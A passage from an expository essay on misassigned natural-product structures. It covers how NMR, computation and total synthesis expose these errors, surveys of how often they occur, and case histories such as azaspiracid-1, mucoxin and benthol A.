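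Shortly afterwards, a comparison of computed and measured carbon shifts disproved the original structure. Reconsidering how the skeleton might have rearranged led to a different structure, whose computed shifts and coupling constants matched the measured ones. According to Chhetri and colleagues, all the HMBC correlations support the two structures equally. They find it hard to see how the original chemists could have avoided the error.

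That seems a little too generous, since the carbon shifts that exposed the error came from the same compound, and someone could have computed the predicted shifts before publication. But a reviewer who checked the drawing against each HMBC signal would have found nothing wrong, and so would a second reviewer. The check was sound, but it could not distinguish these two candidate structures. Doing so required the carbon shifts, and someone also had to think of the alternative structure.

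### Few hydrogens, crowded spectra and impure samples

Molecules with few hydrogens give chemists less evidence of how the atoms connect. Acanthiline A, from a Chinese mangrove, has 14 carbons. In its published structure, one ring holds a single hydrogen, seven bonds away from the nearest hydrogen in the other half of the molecule, so ordinary HMBC signals could barely show how the two halves connect. Novitskiy and Kutateladze, in *DU8ML*, rechecked the structure with a method that computes NMR spectra by density functional theory (DFT), a form of quantum chemistry, and then corrects the results with machine learning. The computed carbon shifts differed from the measured ones by a typical 9.5 ppm, too large an error for the structure to be plausible. After trying 21 alternatives, they settled on one with a typical error of 1.4 ppm. It was a compound already known from a related plant.

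Sometimes the data clearly fit several structures. Cephalandole A has 20 carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms and only ten hydrogens. Elyashberg and Williams recount that a group re-examined its spectra and concluded that four structures were plausible, including the one that earlier chemists had published by mistake. The group chose between them with an atomic force microscope, which can image a single flat molecule by scanning a fine tip across it.

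Hydrogen-rich molecules have the opposite problem, because their signals overlap. The original paper on cordycepol A, from a fungus, reported a NOESY signal between two groups of hydrogens that would be at least 6.4 ångströms apart in the proposed structure, beyond the usual range of NOESY. Chhetri and colleagues suspect that the chemists attributed the signal to the wrong hydrogen, since several hydrogens have signals between 1.00 and 1.50 ppm. They could not confirm this because the raw data were not public. Structure papers often give readers a table of signals already matched to atoms, and a matching error is hard to see from the table.

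A sample may also contain something besides the compound. *Pitfalls in the structural elucidation of small molecules* (Shen, Appendino and Guo, 2022) lists aspergione E, which a group reported isolating from a fungus in 2003. A synthesis in 2015 showed that the compound did not exist. The sample had been a mixture of equal amounts of pergillin, a known substance, and methanol, a common laboratory solvent.

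The molecular formula can also be wrong, in which case the right structure is not among the candidates. In *Brief Overview of Recently Reported Misassigned Natural Products*, Novitskiy and Kutateladze examined panaxolide, a compound reported from Vietnamese ginseng. Most of its computed carbon shifts agreed well with the measured ones, but the shift for the carbon bonded to an OH group was off by more than 10 ppm. Replacing the OH with bromine cut the typical deviation from 3.1 to 0.83 ppm, which implies that the original chemists misread the mass spectrum. The corrected structure was identical to that of aplysistatin, a sea hare compound whose structure chemists had established by crystallography in 1977. Novitskiy and Kutateladze say they do not know how a brominated marine compound got into a mountain plant.

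### How configurations multiply

Chemists who have the correct constitution must still determine the configuration, and a molecule with *n* stereocentres can have up to 2^*n* stereoisomers. Tartaric acid has two stereocentres but only three stereoisomers, because two of the four combinations are the same symmetrical molecule. Ring systems can also have fewer, because some combinations would be too strained to exist. Dichomitol has five stereocentres and 32 possible stereoisomers, or 16 mirror-image pairs.

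Coupling constants and NOESY signals help narrow the list, but both work only over short distances. The chemist can work from one stereocentre to the next in a rigid ring system, but not across a flexible chain between two rigid parts. If a molecule has *k* rigid parts, and the chemist knows the configuration inside each but not how the parts relate, 2^(*k*−1) possibilities remain, counting mirror images as one.

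Small molecules can also be difficult to assign. *Induction of New Aromatic Polyketides from the Marine Actinobacterium Streptomyces griseorubiginosus* describes a compound with 13 carbons and just two stereocentres, which are so far apart that relating their configurations was "very difficult". The marine polycyclic ethers, by contrast, include some very large neurotoxins. Fuwa (2021), in *Synthesis-Driven Stereochemical Assignment of Marine Polycyclic Ether Natural Products*, names stereocentres in flexible regions as a limitation of NMR and thinks that total synthesis must ultimately establish the complete configuration.

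Some measurements may hardly change when the configuration does. For kopsiyunnanine L, a plant alkaloid (a nitrogen-containing natural product), the published structure and its revision differ at one stereocentre. In Novitskiy and Kutateladze's calculations, the typical error in the coupling constants was 0.65 Hz for the published structure and 0.56 Hz for the revised one, too close to show which was right. The carbon shifts did distinguish them, with an error of 2.81 ppm for the published structure and 1.42 ppm for the revised one.

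Small error rates also add up over many stereocentres. If a chemist gets each one right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, a molecule with ten stereocentres will be entirely right only about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). A structure with one of the ten wrong will still agree with most of the data. In their overview of recent errors, Novitskiy and Kutateladze say that mistakes at a few stereocentres are the most frequent kind and by far the more difficult to detect.

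### Borrowing from known compounds

Chemists work out the structure of a 30-carbon molecule by starting from what is already known. If most of a new compound's signals match those of a known relative, they assume that most of the structure matches too and concentrate on the differences. This is sensible and usually right, but if the comparison is misleading, the new structure can be wrong.

Macahydantoins A and B came from the roots of maca, a Peruvian plant. The group that found them confirmed the structure of A by synthesis and took this as evidence for the similar structure they had drawn for B, which was wrong. Another group became suspicious when a third member of the family had a rather different spectrum from B, although their proposed structures differed only by a methoxy group (an oxygen carrying a methyl). They synthesized the published structure of B, and its spectrum did not match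 that of the natural compound, as Elyashberg and colleagues relate.

The related compound used for comparison may itself have been assigned the wrong structure. Chemists assigned the structure of an alkaloid from the tropical shrub *Tabernaemontana bovina* by analogy with a similar compound from another plant, 14β-hydroxymeloyunine. Novitskiy and Kutateladze concluded that the newer compound's published structure had a methoxy group in the wrong position, and that the older compound had a chlorine atom where its discoverers had drawn an OH group. The shared core was correct in both structures.

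A mistake can also affect a whole family of compounds. Ten entries in the survey by Shen and colleagues are briarellins, coral compounds whose structures chemists published between 1995 and 2006. The original evidence for each included comparison with known spectra. A single computational study corrected all ten structures in 2020.

### What the surveys count

The best-known review of such errors, *Chasing Molecules That Were Never There* (2005) by K. C. Nicolaou and Scott Snyder, covers 1990 to 2004. It is usually cited for a count of more than 300 revisions, but Elyashberg and Williams cite it for about 1,000 articles containing structures that needed revision, enough to fill 40 to 45 issues of a journal.

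These figures are hard to reconcile. A paper on natural products often reports several compounds, so there should be more wrong structures than faulty papers, but these figures would mean three times as many faulty papers as revisions. Counting each revision paper along with the original would roughly double the 300, which is still well below the larger figure. Elyashberg and Williams, who both helped to develop a commercial program for determining structures, do not explain where their number comes from, so "more than 300" is the safer figure.

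Later surveys overlap and use different rules, so their totals cannot simply be added. *Structural revisions of natural products by total synthesis* (Maier, 2009) covers errors that synthesis exposed from 2005 to May 2009. Suyama, Gerwick and McPhail tabulated revisions of marine compounds from 2005 to 2010. Chhetri and colleagues discuss 23 cases from 2012 to 2017, which they chose to illustrate different ways of finding an error. Nine of the 23 are revisions based on computed NMR spectra, a share that reflects this selection more than chemistry as a whole.

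The most detailed breakdown is by Shen and colleagues, who collected 215 misassigned marine compounds reported between July 2010 and August 2021.

| What was wrong | Layer of the structure | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds between carbons | Constitution | 13 |
| A ring containing oxygen, nitrogen or sulfur | Constitution | 42 |
| Identity of a functional group | Constitution | 9 |
| Position of a functional group | Constitution | 19 |
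| One stereocentre | Configuration | 55 |
| Several stereocentres | Configuration | 54 |
| Absolute configuration (the mirror image) | Configuration | 17 |
| Geometry of a double bond | Configuration | 6 |

Configuration accounts for 132 of the 215 marine errors, or 61%. Smaller collections give similar proportions. Al-Hamoud (2026), in *False Novelty in Antibacterial Natural-Product Discovery*, cites a set of 21 revised structures, 13 of which had errors in configuration. In six of Al-Hamoud's own eight recent antibacterial cases, only the configuration was wrong. Still, 83 of the marine errors were in the constitution, which two-dimensional NMR is supposed to make routine to determine.

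The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Researchers Reveal Major Pitfalls Plaguing Structural Elucidation of Marine Natural Products* (2022), a summary from Guo's institution, lists the techniques that led to the most errors. Misread NOE data and comparison with known spectra each caused 23% of the errors. Chemical derivatization, in which the chemist converts the compound into a related one and studies that, caused 10%, and mass spectrometry 7%. Total synthesis provided 38% of the corrections, computer-aided methods and reinterpretation of the NMR data about 17% each, and crystallography 9%.

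A fair number of corrections needed no new compound and no crystal, and some errors are very easy to catch. When a group published plantarone as a new compound, two chemists who review new papers for a journal called the structure "impossibly strained" and said it needed revision. The published carbon shifts match those of kojic acid, a well-known substance, to within 0.67 ppm, and Novitskiy and Kutateladze point out that nobody needed a computer to see it. But Shen and colleagues find such impossible structures much less often among misassigned marine compounds than among plant ones, and most of the marine errors looked like reasonable molecules.

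Wrong structures are not limited to natural products. In *Reaction Products Revised and Mechanisms Revisited with Machine Learning-Augmented Computational NMR*, Beduru, Asimbisa and colleagues (2026) correct the published structures of products from laboratory reactions, where the chemists knew the starting materials. In many of these cases, the explanation of how the reaction works also has to change.

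### From counts to a rate

None of these surveys gives the share of published structures that are wrong, because none counts the structures that are right. *DeepSAT* reports about 1,600 new compounds a year from marine organisms and microbes, which would come to about 18,000 over the 11 years that Shen and colleagues cover. The 215 misassignments are 1.2% of that. The comparison is crude, because the 18,000 includes compounds from land microbes and many of the 215 structures date from before 2010, but it gives an idea of how rarely a published structure ends up in a list of errors.

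The true error rate must be higher, because an error is counted only if somebody rechecks the structure and notices. If *e* is the share of structures that are wrong, *r* the chance that anyone rechecks a wrong one, and *d* the chance that the recheck exposes the error, the share that reaches a survey is *e* × *r* × *d*. Suppose rechecks expose 80% of errors. If people recheck half of the wrong structures, 1.2% in the surveys means that 3% were wrong. If they recheck only a tenth, 15% were wrong. The surveys do not measure *r*, so they are compatible with either error rate.

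Several things keep *r* low. Chemists tend to recheck compounds that are medically promising, attractive as targets for synthesis, or odd-looking, so a dull compound with no useful activity may never be rechecked. Marine organisms are also hard to collect again, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Corrections can take decades. Julichrome Q3.5, one of the marine entries, dates from 1970, and a crystal structure corrected it in 2020. Most errors in papers from the last few years have not had time to surface.

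The count also depends on who is looking for errors. Fifteen of the 215 entries rest on a single computational paper, Kutateladze and Reddy's *High-throughput in Silico Structure Validation and Revision of Halogenated Natural Products* (2017). Without that paper, the marine literature would have contained the same errors, but the survey would probably have had about 7% fewer entries.

That paper is a more useful source for an error rate because it reports how many molecules were examined. Kutateladze and Reddy examined 119 and revised 16, or 13%. The errors ranged from single stereocentres to whole carbon skeletons. For tristichone C, from a red alga, the original chemists had offered no experimental evidence for which position held the bromine and which held the chlorine. Chhetri and colleagues report that the computed shift of the chlorine-bearing carbon was off by 6.6 ppm, and that a rearranged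 structure fitted much better.

The 13% is likely to be too high for natural products in general, because the 119 were not a random sample. If they had been, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 21%. Kutateladze and Reddy were developing a correction for carbons bonded to sulfur, chlorine, bromine or iodine, so they chose molecules that contain such carbons. Without a correction, computed shifts are off by more than 10 ppm for a carbon bonded to bromine and more than 30 ppm for one bonded to iodine. Chemists therefore had no quick computational check for this class, and errors in it had probably accumulated for longer than most. But the method biases the figure downward, because it cannot detect a structure that is the exact mirror image of the right one and may pass a wrong stereoisomer whose shifts are close enough.

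Later work by the same group gives similar or higher figures. Novitskiy and Kutateladze put the rate at up to 12–20% for several structural features they consider difficult, including epoxides (three-membered rings with an oxygen). They revised the structures of 35 of nearly 170 alkaloids, about 20%. They describe these examples as "selected arbitrarily", which is better than selecting suspicious ones but is not random sampling.

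All these rates come from one laboratory, which used one family of methods and counted a computed mismatch as an error. Some revisions have independent support. Several corrected structures turned out to be known compounds with matching spectra, and a crystal structure confirmed the group's revision of spirotenuipesine B. Others are disputed. *Bromination of endo-7-norbornene derivatives revisited*, by chemists whose own published structure the group had revised, calls the case a "failure of a computational NMR method" in its subtitle. Novitskiy and Kutateladze describe their revisions as only "the most likely structures". A few mistaken revisions would not change the rate much. If a tenth of the 16 revisions from 2017 were wrong, it would fall from 13% to about 12%.

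Newer surveys show that errors continue, but not how often they occur. Al-Hamoud cites one covering 2019 to 2023 and another covering 2018 to 2025, and argues that if poor instruments were the main cause, there should be markedly fewer recent misassignments than older ones. Al-Hamoud instead blames working habits, since tools that would catch many of the errors already exist and chemists treat them as optional. That may well be true, but the counts are weak evidence for it. Computed spectra have made rechecking much easier, so *r* has probably risen, and the number of revisions could hold steady even as the error rate falls. Saurí describes computed shifts and structure-generating programs as standard practice in the field by 2026. If so, recent structures were tested more strictly before publication than those in the older surveys.

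A reasonable estimate of the error rate for halogenated marine compounds, epoxides and complex alkaloids is between one in eight and one in five. The rate for natural products as a whole is probably lower, perhaps 5 to 10%, though the evidence is also consistent with 2% or 15%. A better estimate would require rechecking every structure in a random sample of a few hundred newly published ones, using a method that does not rely on the original spectra.

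## Total synthesis as a check: how it works and what it costs

Total synthesis tests a proposed structure by building the molecule and comparing its spectra with those of the natural product. This test doesn't rely on anyone's interpretation of the original spectra, but synthesizing a large natural product can take a team several years.

### How chemists test a drawing

A chemist starts a total synthesis on paper, taking the drawn molecule apart bond by bond, each time choosing a bond that a known reaction could form, until the pieces are simple enough to buy. Benthol A has a chain of 72 carbons and comes from a single-celled marine organism. In *Total Synthesis of Benthol A*, Huang, Tomio and colleagues (2026) divided it into three large pieces of similar size, made the pieces separately and joined them near the end. The route has 93 steps in total, but only 32 in its longest linear sequence,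 which is the longest series of reactions from a purchased starting material to the finished molecule.

The length of that sequence matters because losses multiply. If every step converts a fraction *y* of the material into the wanted product, *n* steps leave *y*^*n* of it. Benthol A's longest sequence had an overall yield of about 1.2%, or an average of 87% per step. For the shellfish toxin azaspiracid-1, *A Total Synthesis Detective Story* (Freemantle, 2004) reports a longest sequence of 50 steps with an overall yield of 0.00017%. That is an average of 77% per step, only 10 points lower, but the chemists needed nearly 600,000 molecules of starting material for each molecule of toxin.

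Many of the steps add nothing to the skeleton. Benthol A has 22 OH groups that would react at the wrong moment if left exposed, so the chemists capped them with removable "protecting groups". The last intermediate still carried 19 of these. After the chemists removed them, the finished compound partly decomposed on silica gel, the standard material for purifying such products. Nobody had reported this sensitivity, and Huang and colleagues had to work out a gentler way to purify the compound.

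The comparison itself is quick. The chemist compares the shifts of the synthetic and natural samples atom by atom, then their coupling constants, and may also check that the two travel at the same speed in chromatography. But both samples have to be measured under the same conditions. Yan, Garzan and colleagues, in *A Minimalist NMR Approach for the Structural Revision of Mucoxin* (2010), made the proposed structure of mucoxin, a compound from the leaves of a tropical tree, and found that one of its coupling constants was 3 Hz in chloroform and 7.3 Hz in methanol. The published data also have to be right. When they eventually made the correct structure, one carbon still seemed to be 0.8 ppm off. The original spectrum suggested that someone had miscopied the value into the table.

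The chemist also has to check that the molecule they made matches the drawing. A reaction that creates a stereocentre can produce the wrong arrangement, or a mixture of the right and wrong ones, so synthetic chemists verify the structure repeatedly during the synthesis. For the antibiotic CJ-16,264, Nicolaou, Shah and colleagues crystallised several intermediates and determined their structures by X-ray (*Total Synthesis and Structural Revision of Antibiotic CJ-16,264*, 2015). Knowing the starting materials and being able to test each stage gives the chemist a big advantage over someone who has only the natural compound.

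### What a mismatch and a match establish

A mismatch rules out only one candidate structure, and a great many may remain. When K. C. Nicolaou's group synthesized the published structure of vannusal B, a marine compound with 30 carbons, its spectra were similar to those of the natural product but did not match. Chemistry World's *Vannusal B* reported that the chemists had no alternative structure to suggest.

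Other refutations have also left the right answer open. Liao, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Total Synthesis of Nicrophorusamide A and Structural Disproof* that the proposed structure of noursamycin A, a ring-shaped peptide, was wrong. For banyasin A, chemists made four diastereomers (stereoisomers that are not mirror images of one another), but none had the right NMR spectra. *Total synthesis of the putative structure of the proposed Banyasin A* reports that one of the four rotated polarised light by −45.6°, against −45.3° for the natural product, so anyone who compared only that number would have accepted a wrong structure.

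Synthesizing several stereoisomers of a proposed structure can show that its constitution, meaning which atoms are bonded to which, is wrong. The constitution proposed for novofumigatamide, a fungal compound, allows only four diastereomers. *Total Synthesis of the Proposed Structure of (−)-Novofumigatamide, Isomers Thereof, and Analogues* describes the synthesis of three of them and a close relative of the fourth. None of their spectra matched the natural product's, so the chemists concluded that the proposed constitution was wrong, though they still did not know the right one.

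A match supports the proposed structure to the extent that no other candidate would match as well. Synthesis is good at distinguishing similar candidates because it compares two measured spectra. The correct isomer of benthol A differed from the natural product by much less than 0.1 ppm at every carbon, while an isomer with one wrong stereocentre out of 35 was off by up to 2.5 ppm. Computed shifts are much less precise. In the revisions by Novitskiy and Kutateladze, they typically differed from the measured values by around 1 ppm, even for the structures that the chemists accepted.

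But some rival structures, such as mirror images, do have matching spectra. Chemists distinguish mirror images by optical rotation, the direction in which a solution turns polarised light. When a flexible chain separates two groups of stereocentres, reversing all of those in one group may also barely change the spectrum. And if a natural product's spectra are incomplete, there are fewer places where a synthetic sample's spectra could differ from them.

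### The search after a mismatch

Azaspiracid-1 shows how much work can remain after total synthesis has disproved a proposed structure. In November 1995, people in the Netherlands fell ill after eating mussels from Killary Harbour in Ireland. Takeshi Yasumoto, Masayuki Satake and their co-workers at Tohoku University isolated 2 milligrams of the toxin responsible, and in 1998 they used NMR and mass spectrometry to propose a structure with nine rings and 20 stereocentres. They could not determine how the configurations of its two halves were related, which left two possible diastereomers.

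Nicolaou's group made both, and neither matched the toxin. The review *Azaspiracid Shellfish Poisoning* dates this to 2003 and notes that the synthetic compound differed from the toxin in its NMR spectrum and in chromatography. Nicolaou told Freemantle that "the real odyssey" began then.

The first clue that a double bond in the toxin might be one position away from where the original chemists had drawn it came from lissoketal, a smaller marine compound with a similar region and a very similar spectrum. Nicolaou's group made a four-ring fragment with the double bond moved, but this was also wrong. They then worked with Satake's group, which cut some of its tiny remaining supply of the natural toxin into two pieces. Comparing each piece with synthetic material showed that one was correct as drawn and all the errors were in the four-ring piece.

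That piece has seven stereocentres and so 2^7 = 128 possible configurations, too many to make. Modelling by hand and computer reduced these to two. The first was less stable in acid than the natural fragment. The second matched, but there was too little natural material to tell which mirror image it was, so the chemists made both. They built the whole molecule with one, found it was wrong, and built it again with the other, and the spectra matched in 2004.

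The successful route took 96 steps and gave about 10 milligrams. *Total Synthesis and Structural Elucidation of Azaspiracid-1*, the paper by Nicolaou, Koftis and colleagues that gave the final assignment, has at least ten authors. Joe Sweeney, a chemist at the University of Reading, told Freemantle that a large and highly skilled team had been essential. Even after this work, chemists revised the structure of a close relative, azaspiracid-3, again in 2018, though an earlier synthesis had seemed to confirm it.

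The search for vannusal B's correct structure took longer. After refuting the structure published in 1999, Nicolaou, Ortiz and colleagues (2010) made eight diastereomers, using the NMR data and what they learned from each synthesis to choose the next. They reported the correct structure 11 years after the original proposal.

### Making fewer isomers

Large molecules have far too many possible configurations for a chemist to make them all. Several methods reduce the number, but they depend on assumptions about which parts of a molecule affect which signals.

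Fuwa describes two approaches to determining the configuration of a side chain of maitotoxin, a marine toxin with 142 carbons. The side chain has 128 possible stereoisomers. The groups of Tachibana and Yasumoto used coupling constants and NOE signals to settle every stereochemical relationship in the chain except one, which left two model compounds to make. Yoshito Kishi's group instead divided the chain where two CH2 groups separate its stereocentres, and made all eight diastereomers of each part. One diastereomer of each part matched maitotoxin, and the group then needed only two models of the whole side chain to show how the parts were related. This took 18 compounds instead of 128. Dividing the chain works because the configuration of one part hardly affects the signals of the other.

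Mucoxin required a different approach because its stereocentres are close together. Chemists isolated 1.8 milligrams of it in 1996. Babak Borhan's group synthesized the published structure in 2006, and its spectra did not match those of the natural product. The signals differed at most of the stereocentres, so they gave little idea of where the mistake was. Seven stereocentres were in doubt, giving 2^7 = 128 stereoisomers, or 64 if each pair of mirror images is counted as one.

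To avoid making all 64, Yan and colleagues, from Borhan's group, first showed that they could leave off the molecule's long tails. In a shortened version of the published structure, the hydrogen shifts near the stereocentres matched those of the full-length molecule to within 0.02 ppm. They then made 12 shortened diastereomers, none of which matched natural mucoxin, and looked for patterns in the spectra. For example, the hydrogen at carbon 8 always had a shift above 3.8 ppm with one arrangement of carbons 8 and 9, and below 3.5 ppm with the other. In natural mucoxin the shift is 3.42 ppm, so it has the second arrangement.

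They found four such patterns. Each halved the list of 64 candidates, leaving four. They had already made and rejected two of these among their first 12, so they made the other two. One matched, and so did its full-length version. The original chemists had got the geometry of both oxygen-containing rings wrong. They had inferred it from the absence of NOESY signals, which is weak evidence in five-membered rings.

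Yan and colleagues acknowledged that one of the 12 compounds did not fit one of the four patterns. They used the pattern anyway, planning to revisit it if no candidate matched. This was sensible because the final synthesis also tested the reasoning used to select the candidate, so a mistaken rule would probably have led to another mismatch rather than a false answer.

Chemists can also save money on the starting material, as they did with CJ-16,264. A group isolated this antibiotic from a fungus in 2001, and its proposed configuration looked suspicious because it differed from those of related compounds. Making the proposed structure required (S)-citronellal, which cost $33 a gram, while the mirror image of (S)-citronellal cost 30 cents a gram. Nicolaou and colleagues therefore made the mirror image of the proposed structure, which would have the same NMR spectrum. In the final reaction,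 one stereocentre switched spontaneously to a more stable arrangement than the published one, so they were testing the proposed structure with that centre corrected.

The first isomer did not match the natural product, so the chemists made three more diastereomers, and the spectra of one agreed. However, it rotated polarised light by −9.8°, while the natural antibiotic had rotated it by +27.3°, so they had made the wrong mirror image. They repeated the synthesis from the expensive form of citronellal and measured +7.7°. They accepted this result because the sign agreed, although the rotation was less than a third of the published value. They also made another diastereomer in this second series, which brought the total to six isomers.

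### Catching the error in a fragment

Chemists can sometimes discover that a proposed structure is wrong before they finish making the molecule. Benthol A has 35 stereocentres and four double bonds that can each take two arrangements, which gives 2^39 = 549,755,813,888 possible stereoisomers, according to the Max-Planck-Institut für Kohlenforschung's *How hard can that be?* (2026). The chemists who proposed its structure in 2021 got only one stereocentre wrong, at carbon 40. They had assigned it by calculation alone because overlapping signals ruled out the usual NMR methods.

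Huang and colleagues compared each large piece with the matching region of the natural product before joining the pieces. They could do this because the original team had cut benthol A into five smaller molecules with ozone and published their spectra. The Huang group's first fragment, treated in the same way, agreed to within 0.05 ppm for all 16 carbons. The central fragment differed by up to several ppm between carbons 31 and 40. One coupling constant there was 7.8 Hz, compared with 1.2 Hz in a piece of the natural product.

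To find the cause, they made a smaller piece of this region in two versions that differed only at carbon 40. The version with the published configuration had a coupling constant of 6.9 Hz, and the version with the opposite configuration had 1.8 Hz, close to the natural value. They rebuilt the central fragment with the opposite configuration at carbon 40, and it matched the natural product well.

By this stage they had strong evidence against the published structure without having made it. They then completed both full molecules for proof. The corrected one matched the natural product throughout, while the published one differed from it at every carbon from 33 to 44 and agreed elsewhere. Huang and colleagues note that establishing the configuration of amphidinol 3, a related compound, took 20 years and that chemists had to correct eight of its 25 stereocentres.

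Testing fragments takes less work than testing the whole molecule and makes errors easier to locate, but a fragment's signals must depend little on the missing parts. The signals from atoms at the cut ends never match those of the whole molecule, and an error at the point where two fragments join would show up only after the chemist joined them.

More recent work sometimes reverses the order, finding the correct structure by NMR and then confirming it by synthesis. In *Caylobolide B*, George, Elsadek and colleagues (2025) studied a compound from marine cyanobacteria that other chemists had first reported in 2010. Its long chain has OH groups at regular intervals, so many of its atoms have nearly identical surroundings and their NMR signals overlap. Very high-resolution spectra separated these signals and showed that the original chemists had placed a set of three OH groups eight carbons away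 from its true position, so no one had to synthesize the old structure to refute it.

The sample also contained a second compound, *iso*-caylobolide B, which appeared to differ only at carbon 36. George and colleagues designed a route that introduced this stereocentre late, so both versions could share the early steps. They had already used four of their five building blocks in syntheses of related compounds. Each product matched one of the natural compounds. The NMR work left the natural samples intact, so the chemists could use them for biological tests. In earlier work on caylobolide A, they had used up the material to determine its structure.

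The chemists used synthesis much more efficiently by making two well-chosen candidates instead of starting with a wrong one. But this approach requires a good analysis of the spectra beforehand, and the synthesis tests that analysis independently only because a wrong candidate could still have failed.

### When the synthesis is easy

Synthesizing a small molecule's proposed structure can take less work than debating it. *Recent Achievements in Total Synthesis for Integral Structural Revisions* (Ha, Kim and Paek, 2022) describes echinosulfone A, a sponge compound whose correct structure took only three steps to make. Yet the incorrect structure, published in 1999, stood until 2020. The correction also led the chemists to propose new structures for four related compounds, echinosulfonic acids A to D.

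Boholamide A is larger, but other chemists revised its structure within about 15 months of its first publication in 2020. They made the published structure, found that the signals of six carbons didn't match those of the natural product, suspected carbon 6, and made the version with that stereocentre inverted. Its hydrogen spectrum was identical to that of the natural product, though two carbon shifts still differed slightly. Ha and colleagues fairly call it the most plausible structure to date.

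TIC10 is a cancer drug candidate whose patent relied on a wrong structure from a US National Cancer Institute database. It was an easy target for synthesis, with 24 carbons and no stereocentres, but nobody checked its structure in time. The patent's drawing shows three fused rings in a straight line.

In 2014 Kim Janda's group at Scripps reported that they had made the compound as drawn and found it inactive. A sample from the National Cancer Institute was active, and its three rings turned out to be joined at an angle. A biological test of the synthetic compound had exposed the error before anyone closely compared the spectra.

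The drug's development continued despite the error, because only the drawing of the active compound was wrong. The angular compound went into clinical trials as ONC201. In August 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave it accelerated approval, under the name dordaviprone, for a rare brain tumour with a particular mutation. The main consequence for the developers seems to have been the patent dispute with Scripps. Any laboratory that made its own supply from the patent would have been studying an inactive compound.

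Checking the structures of echinosulfone A and TIC10 took little effort, yet both errors went uncorrected, one of them for two decades. Even when a check is easy, someone needs a reason to do it.

### What it costs to propose, refute and replace

The records of azaspiracid-1, mucoxin and benthol A contain enough detail to compare the work of proposing a structure with the work of testing it.

| | Azaspiracid-1 | Mucoxin | Benthol A |
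|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing the structure | 2 mg of toxin, NMR and mass spectrometry (1998) | 1.8 mg of compound, NMR and mass spectrometry (1996) | NMR, chemical degradation and computed spectra (2021) |
| Refuting it | Two full molecules (2003) | One full molecule (2006) | A central fragment, then one full molecule as proof (2026) |
| Finding and confirming the replacement | At least four versions of one fragment and two more full molecules (2004) | 14 shortened molecules and one full molecule (2010) | Two small pieces, a new central fragment and one full molecule (2026) |
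| Steps to the corrected molecule | 96, with 50 in the longest sequence | No count available | 93, with 32 in the longest sequence |

The dates overstate the work involved in testing a structure. Mucoxin's wrong structure stood for ten years before its refutation, but nobody was working on it for all of that time. Hours of skilled work would be a better measure, but none of these groups reports them. For illustration, if an average step takes one chemist a week, 96 steps take nearly two years, even if every reaction works the first time. Interpreting the spectra of a complex compound can take several months. On these figures, testing takes several times as long as interpreting the spectra, and the ratio is probably higher in practice, because chemists also try many reactions that fail and are left out of the final step count.

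To propose a structure, a team has to collect the organism and purify the compound as well as interpret spectra. The team that proposed benthol A also had to cut it up and analyse the pieces, work that Huang and colleagues call a "tour de force". A review of the vannusals, *Structures, Biological Activities and Phylogenetic Relationships of Terpenoids from Marine Ciliates*, describes working out their structures as "extremely challenging". If all of this counts as producing the answer, the difference in work between proposing a structure and checking it by synthesis is smaller. It still seems clear that a full synthesis takes more work for the largest molecules.

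However, much of the work in these famous cases went into finding the right structure after the check had ended with the refutation of the proposed one. That meant producing a new answer, which would have been difficult whoever had tried it. Borhan's group refuted mucoxin's proposed structure with one molecule and needed another 15, most of them shortened, to replace it. For CJ-16,264, one isomer refuted the structure and five more were needed to replace it. For vannusal B, the numbers were one and eight. The work on azaspiracid-1 also included a good deal of new research, so counting all of it as checking overstates the effort a check takes.

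Even in this strict sense, the check is laborious. It requires synthesizing the whole molecule, or at least a large fragment of it, and confirming a correct structure takes as much work as refuting a wrong one. If 5 to 10% of published structures are wrong, as estimated above, chemists who synthesized every new compound would make 10 to 20 molecules for each error they found. They report too many new compounds each year to do this for all of them. Some chemists argue that software could have exposed many of these errors without any synthesis, which would make checking much easier relative to producing a structure.

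A refutation may also be all that a checker needs. A journal could reject a structure because of a mismatch, without knowing the correct one. But a refutation alone is of little help to a chemist who needs the correct structure to make a drug or a test for a toxin.

### What else a synthesis produces

Synthetic chemists would reasonably object to counting all this work as checking, because they rarely make a natural product only to test its structure. A synthesis also supplies material that occurs naturally only in tiny amounts, and chemists often have to invent reactions for it that others can then use.

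The synthesis of azaspiracid-1 was useful beyond checking the toxin's structure. Contaminated shellfish had been the only source of the toxin, and regulators needed a pure standard to validate chemical tests that could replace injecting mice. Laboratories also wanted it for developing antibodies that detect the toxin in seafood. Nicolaou's group made 10 milligrams, five times as much as the original chemists had isolated in 1998. The synthesis of benthol A, which is active against the malaria parasite, produced enough material for further biological tests. It also produced a new reaction for building pairs of neighbouring OH groups. Liao and colleagues took the strategy used to disprove noursamycin A's structure and made a related natural product for the first time.

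A synthesis produces both the molecule and a check on its proposed structure, so how much of the work counts as checking depends on why the group made the molecule. If they would have made it anyway, the check adds only the work of recording and comparing the spectra, perhaps a few days. If they made it solely to test the proposed structure, the whole synthesis counts as checking. Most projects fall in between. Nicolaou's group, for example, said they made CJ-16,264 both because they doubted its structure and because of its antibiotic activity.

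The objection is weaker when the structure is wrong. The first two azaspiracid molecules were not the toxin, so they could not serve as a standard for it. Ian Paterson, a chemist at Cambridge, told Freemantle that it can be "painfully frustrating" to discover that one has been chasing "phantom molecules". The reactions and some of the intermediates were still useful, but the chemists had to redo much of the work to get the material they wanted.

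These benefits also help explain why chemists seldom recheck dull compounds. Synthesizing one offers little besides the check, so its proposed structure may stay untested even if the synthesis would be fairly easy.

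## When synthesis or crystallography gives the wrong verdict

Matching syntheses and crystal structures have both confirmed molecular structures that were wrong, though chemists usually treat either as conclusive. Nobody has counted how often this happens. The known cases are notorious partly because they are unusual, and the two methods have corrected far more errors than they have caused. Chemists have studied these cases closely enough to say which step failed.

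### Patchouli alcohol

Patchouli alcohol makes up about 40% of the patchouli oil used in perfumes. Treibs proposed a structure for it in 1949. In the early 1960s Büchi's group synthesized the compound from camphor, whose structure was well established, and proposed a new structure based on that synthesis. *The enzyme mechanism of patchoulol synthase*, a study of how the plant makes the compound, recounts that Büchi's structure was also wrong, because of an unexpected rearrangement.

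A synthesis supports a proposed structure only if every reaction made the change that the chemists intended. Büchi's group had made patchouli alcohol, so their product matched the natural compound. However, the carbon skeleton had rearranged during the synthesis, and the product did not have the structure the group had planned. Comparing two samples can't reveal this kind of error, because it shows only whether they are the same compound, not whether either has the proposed structure.

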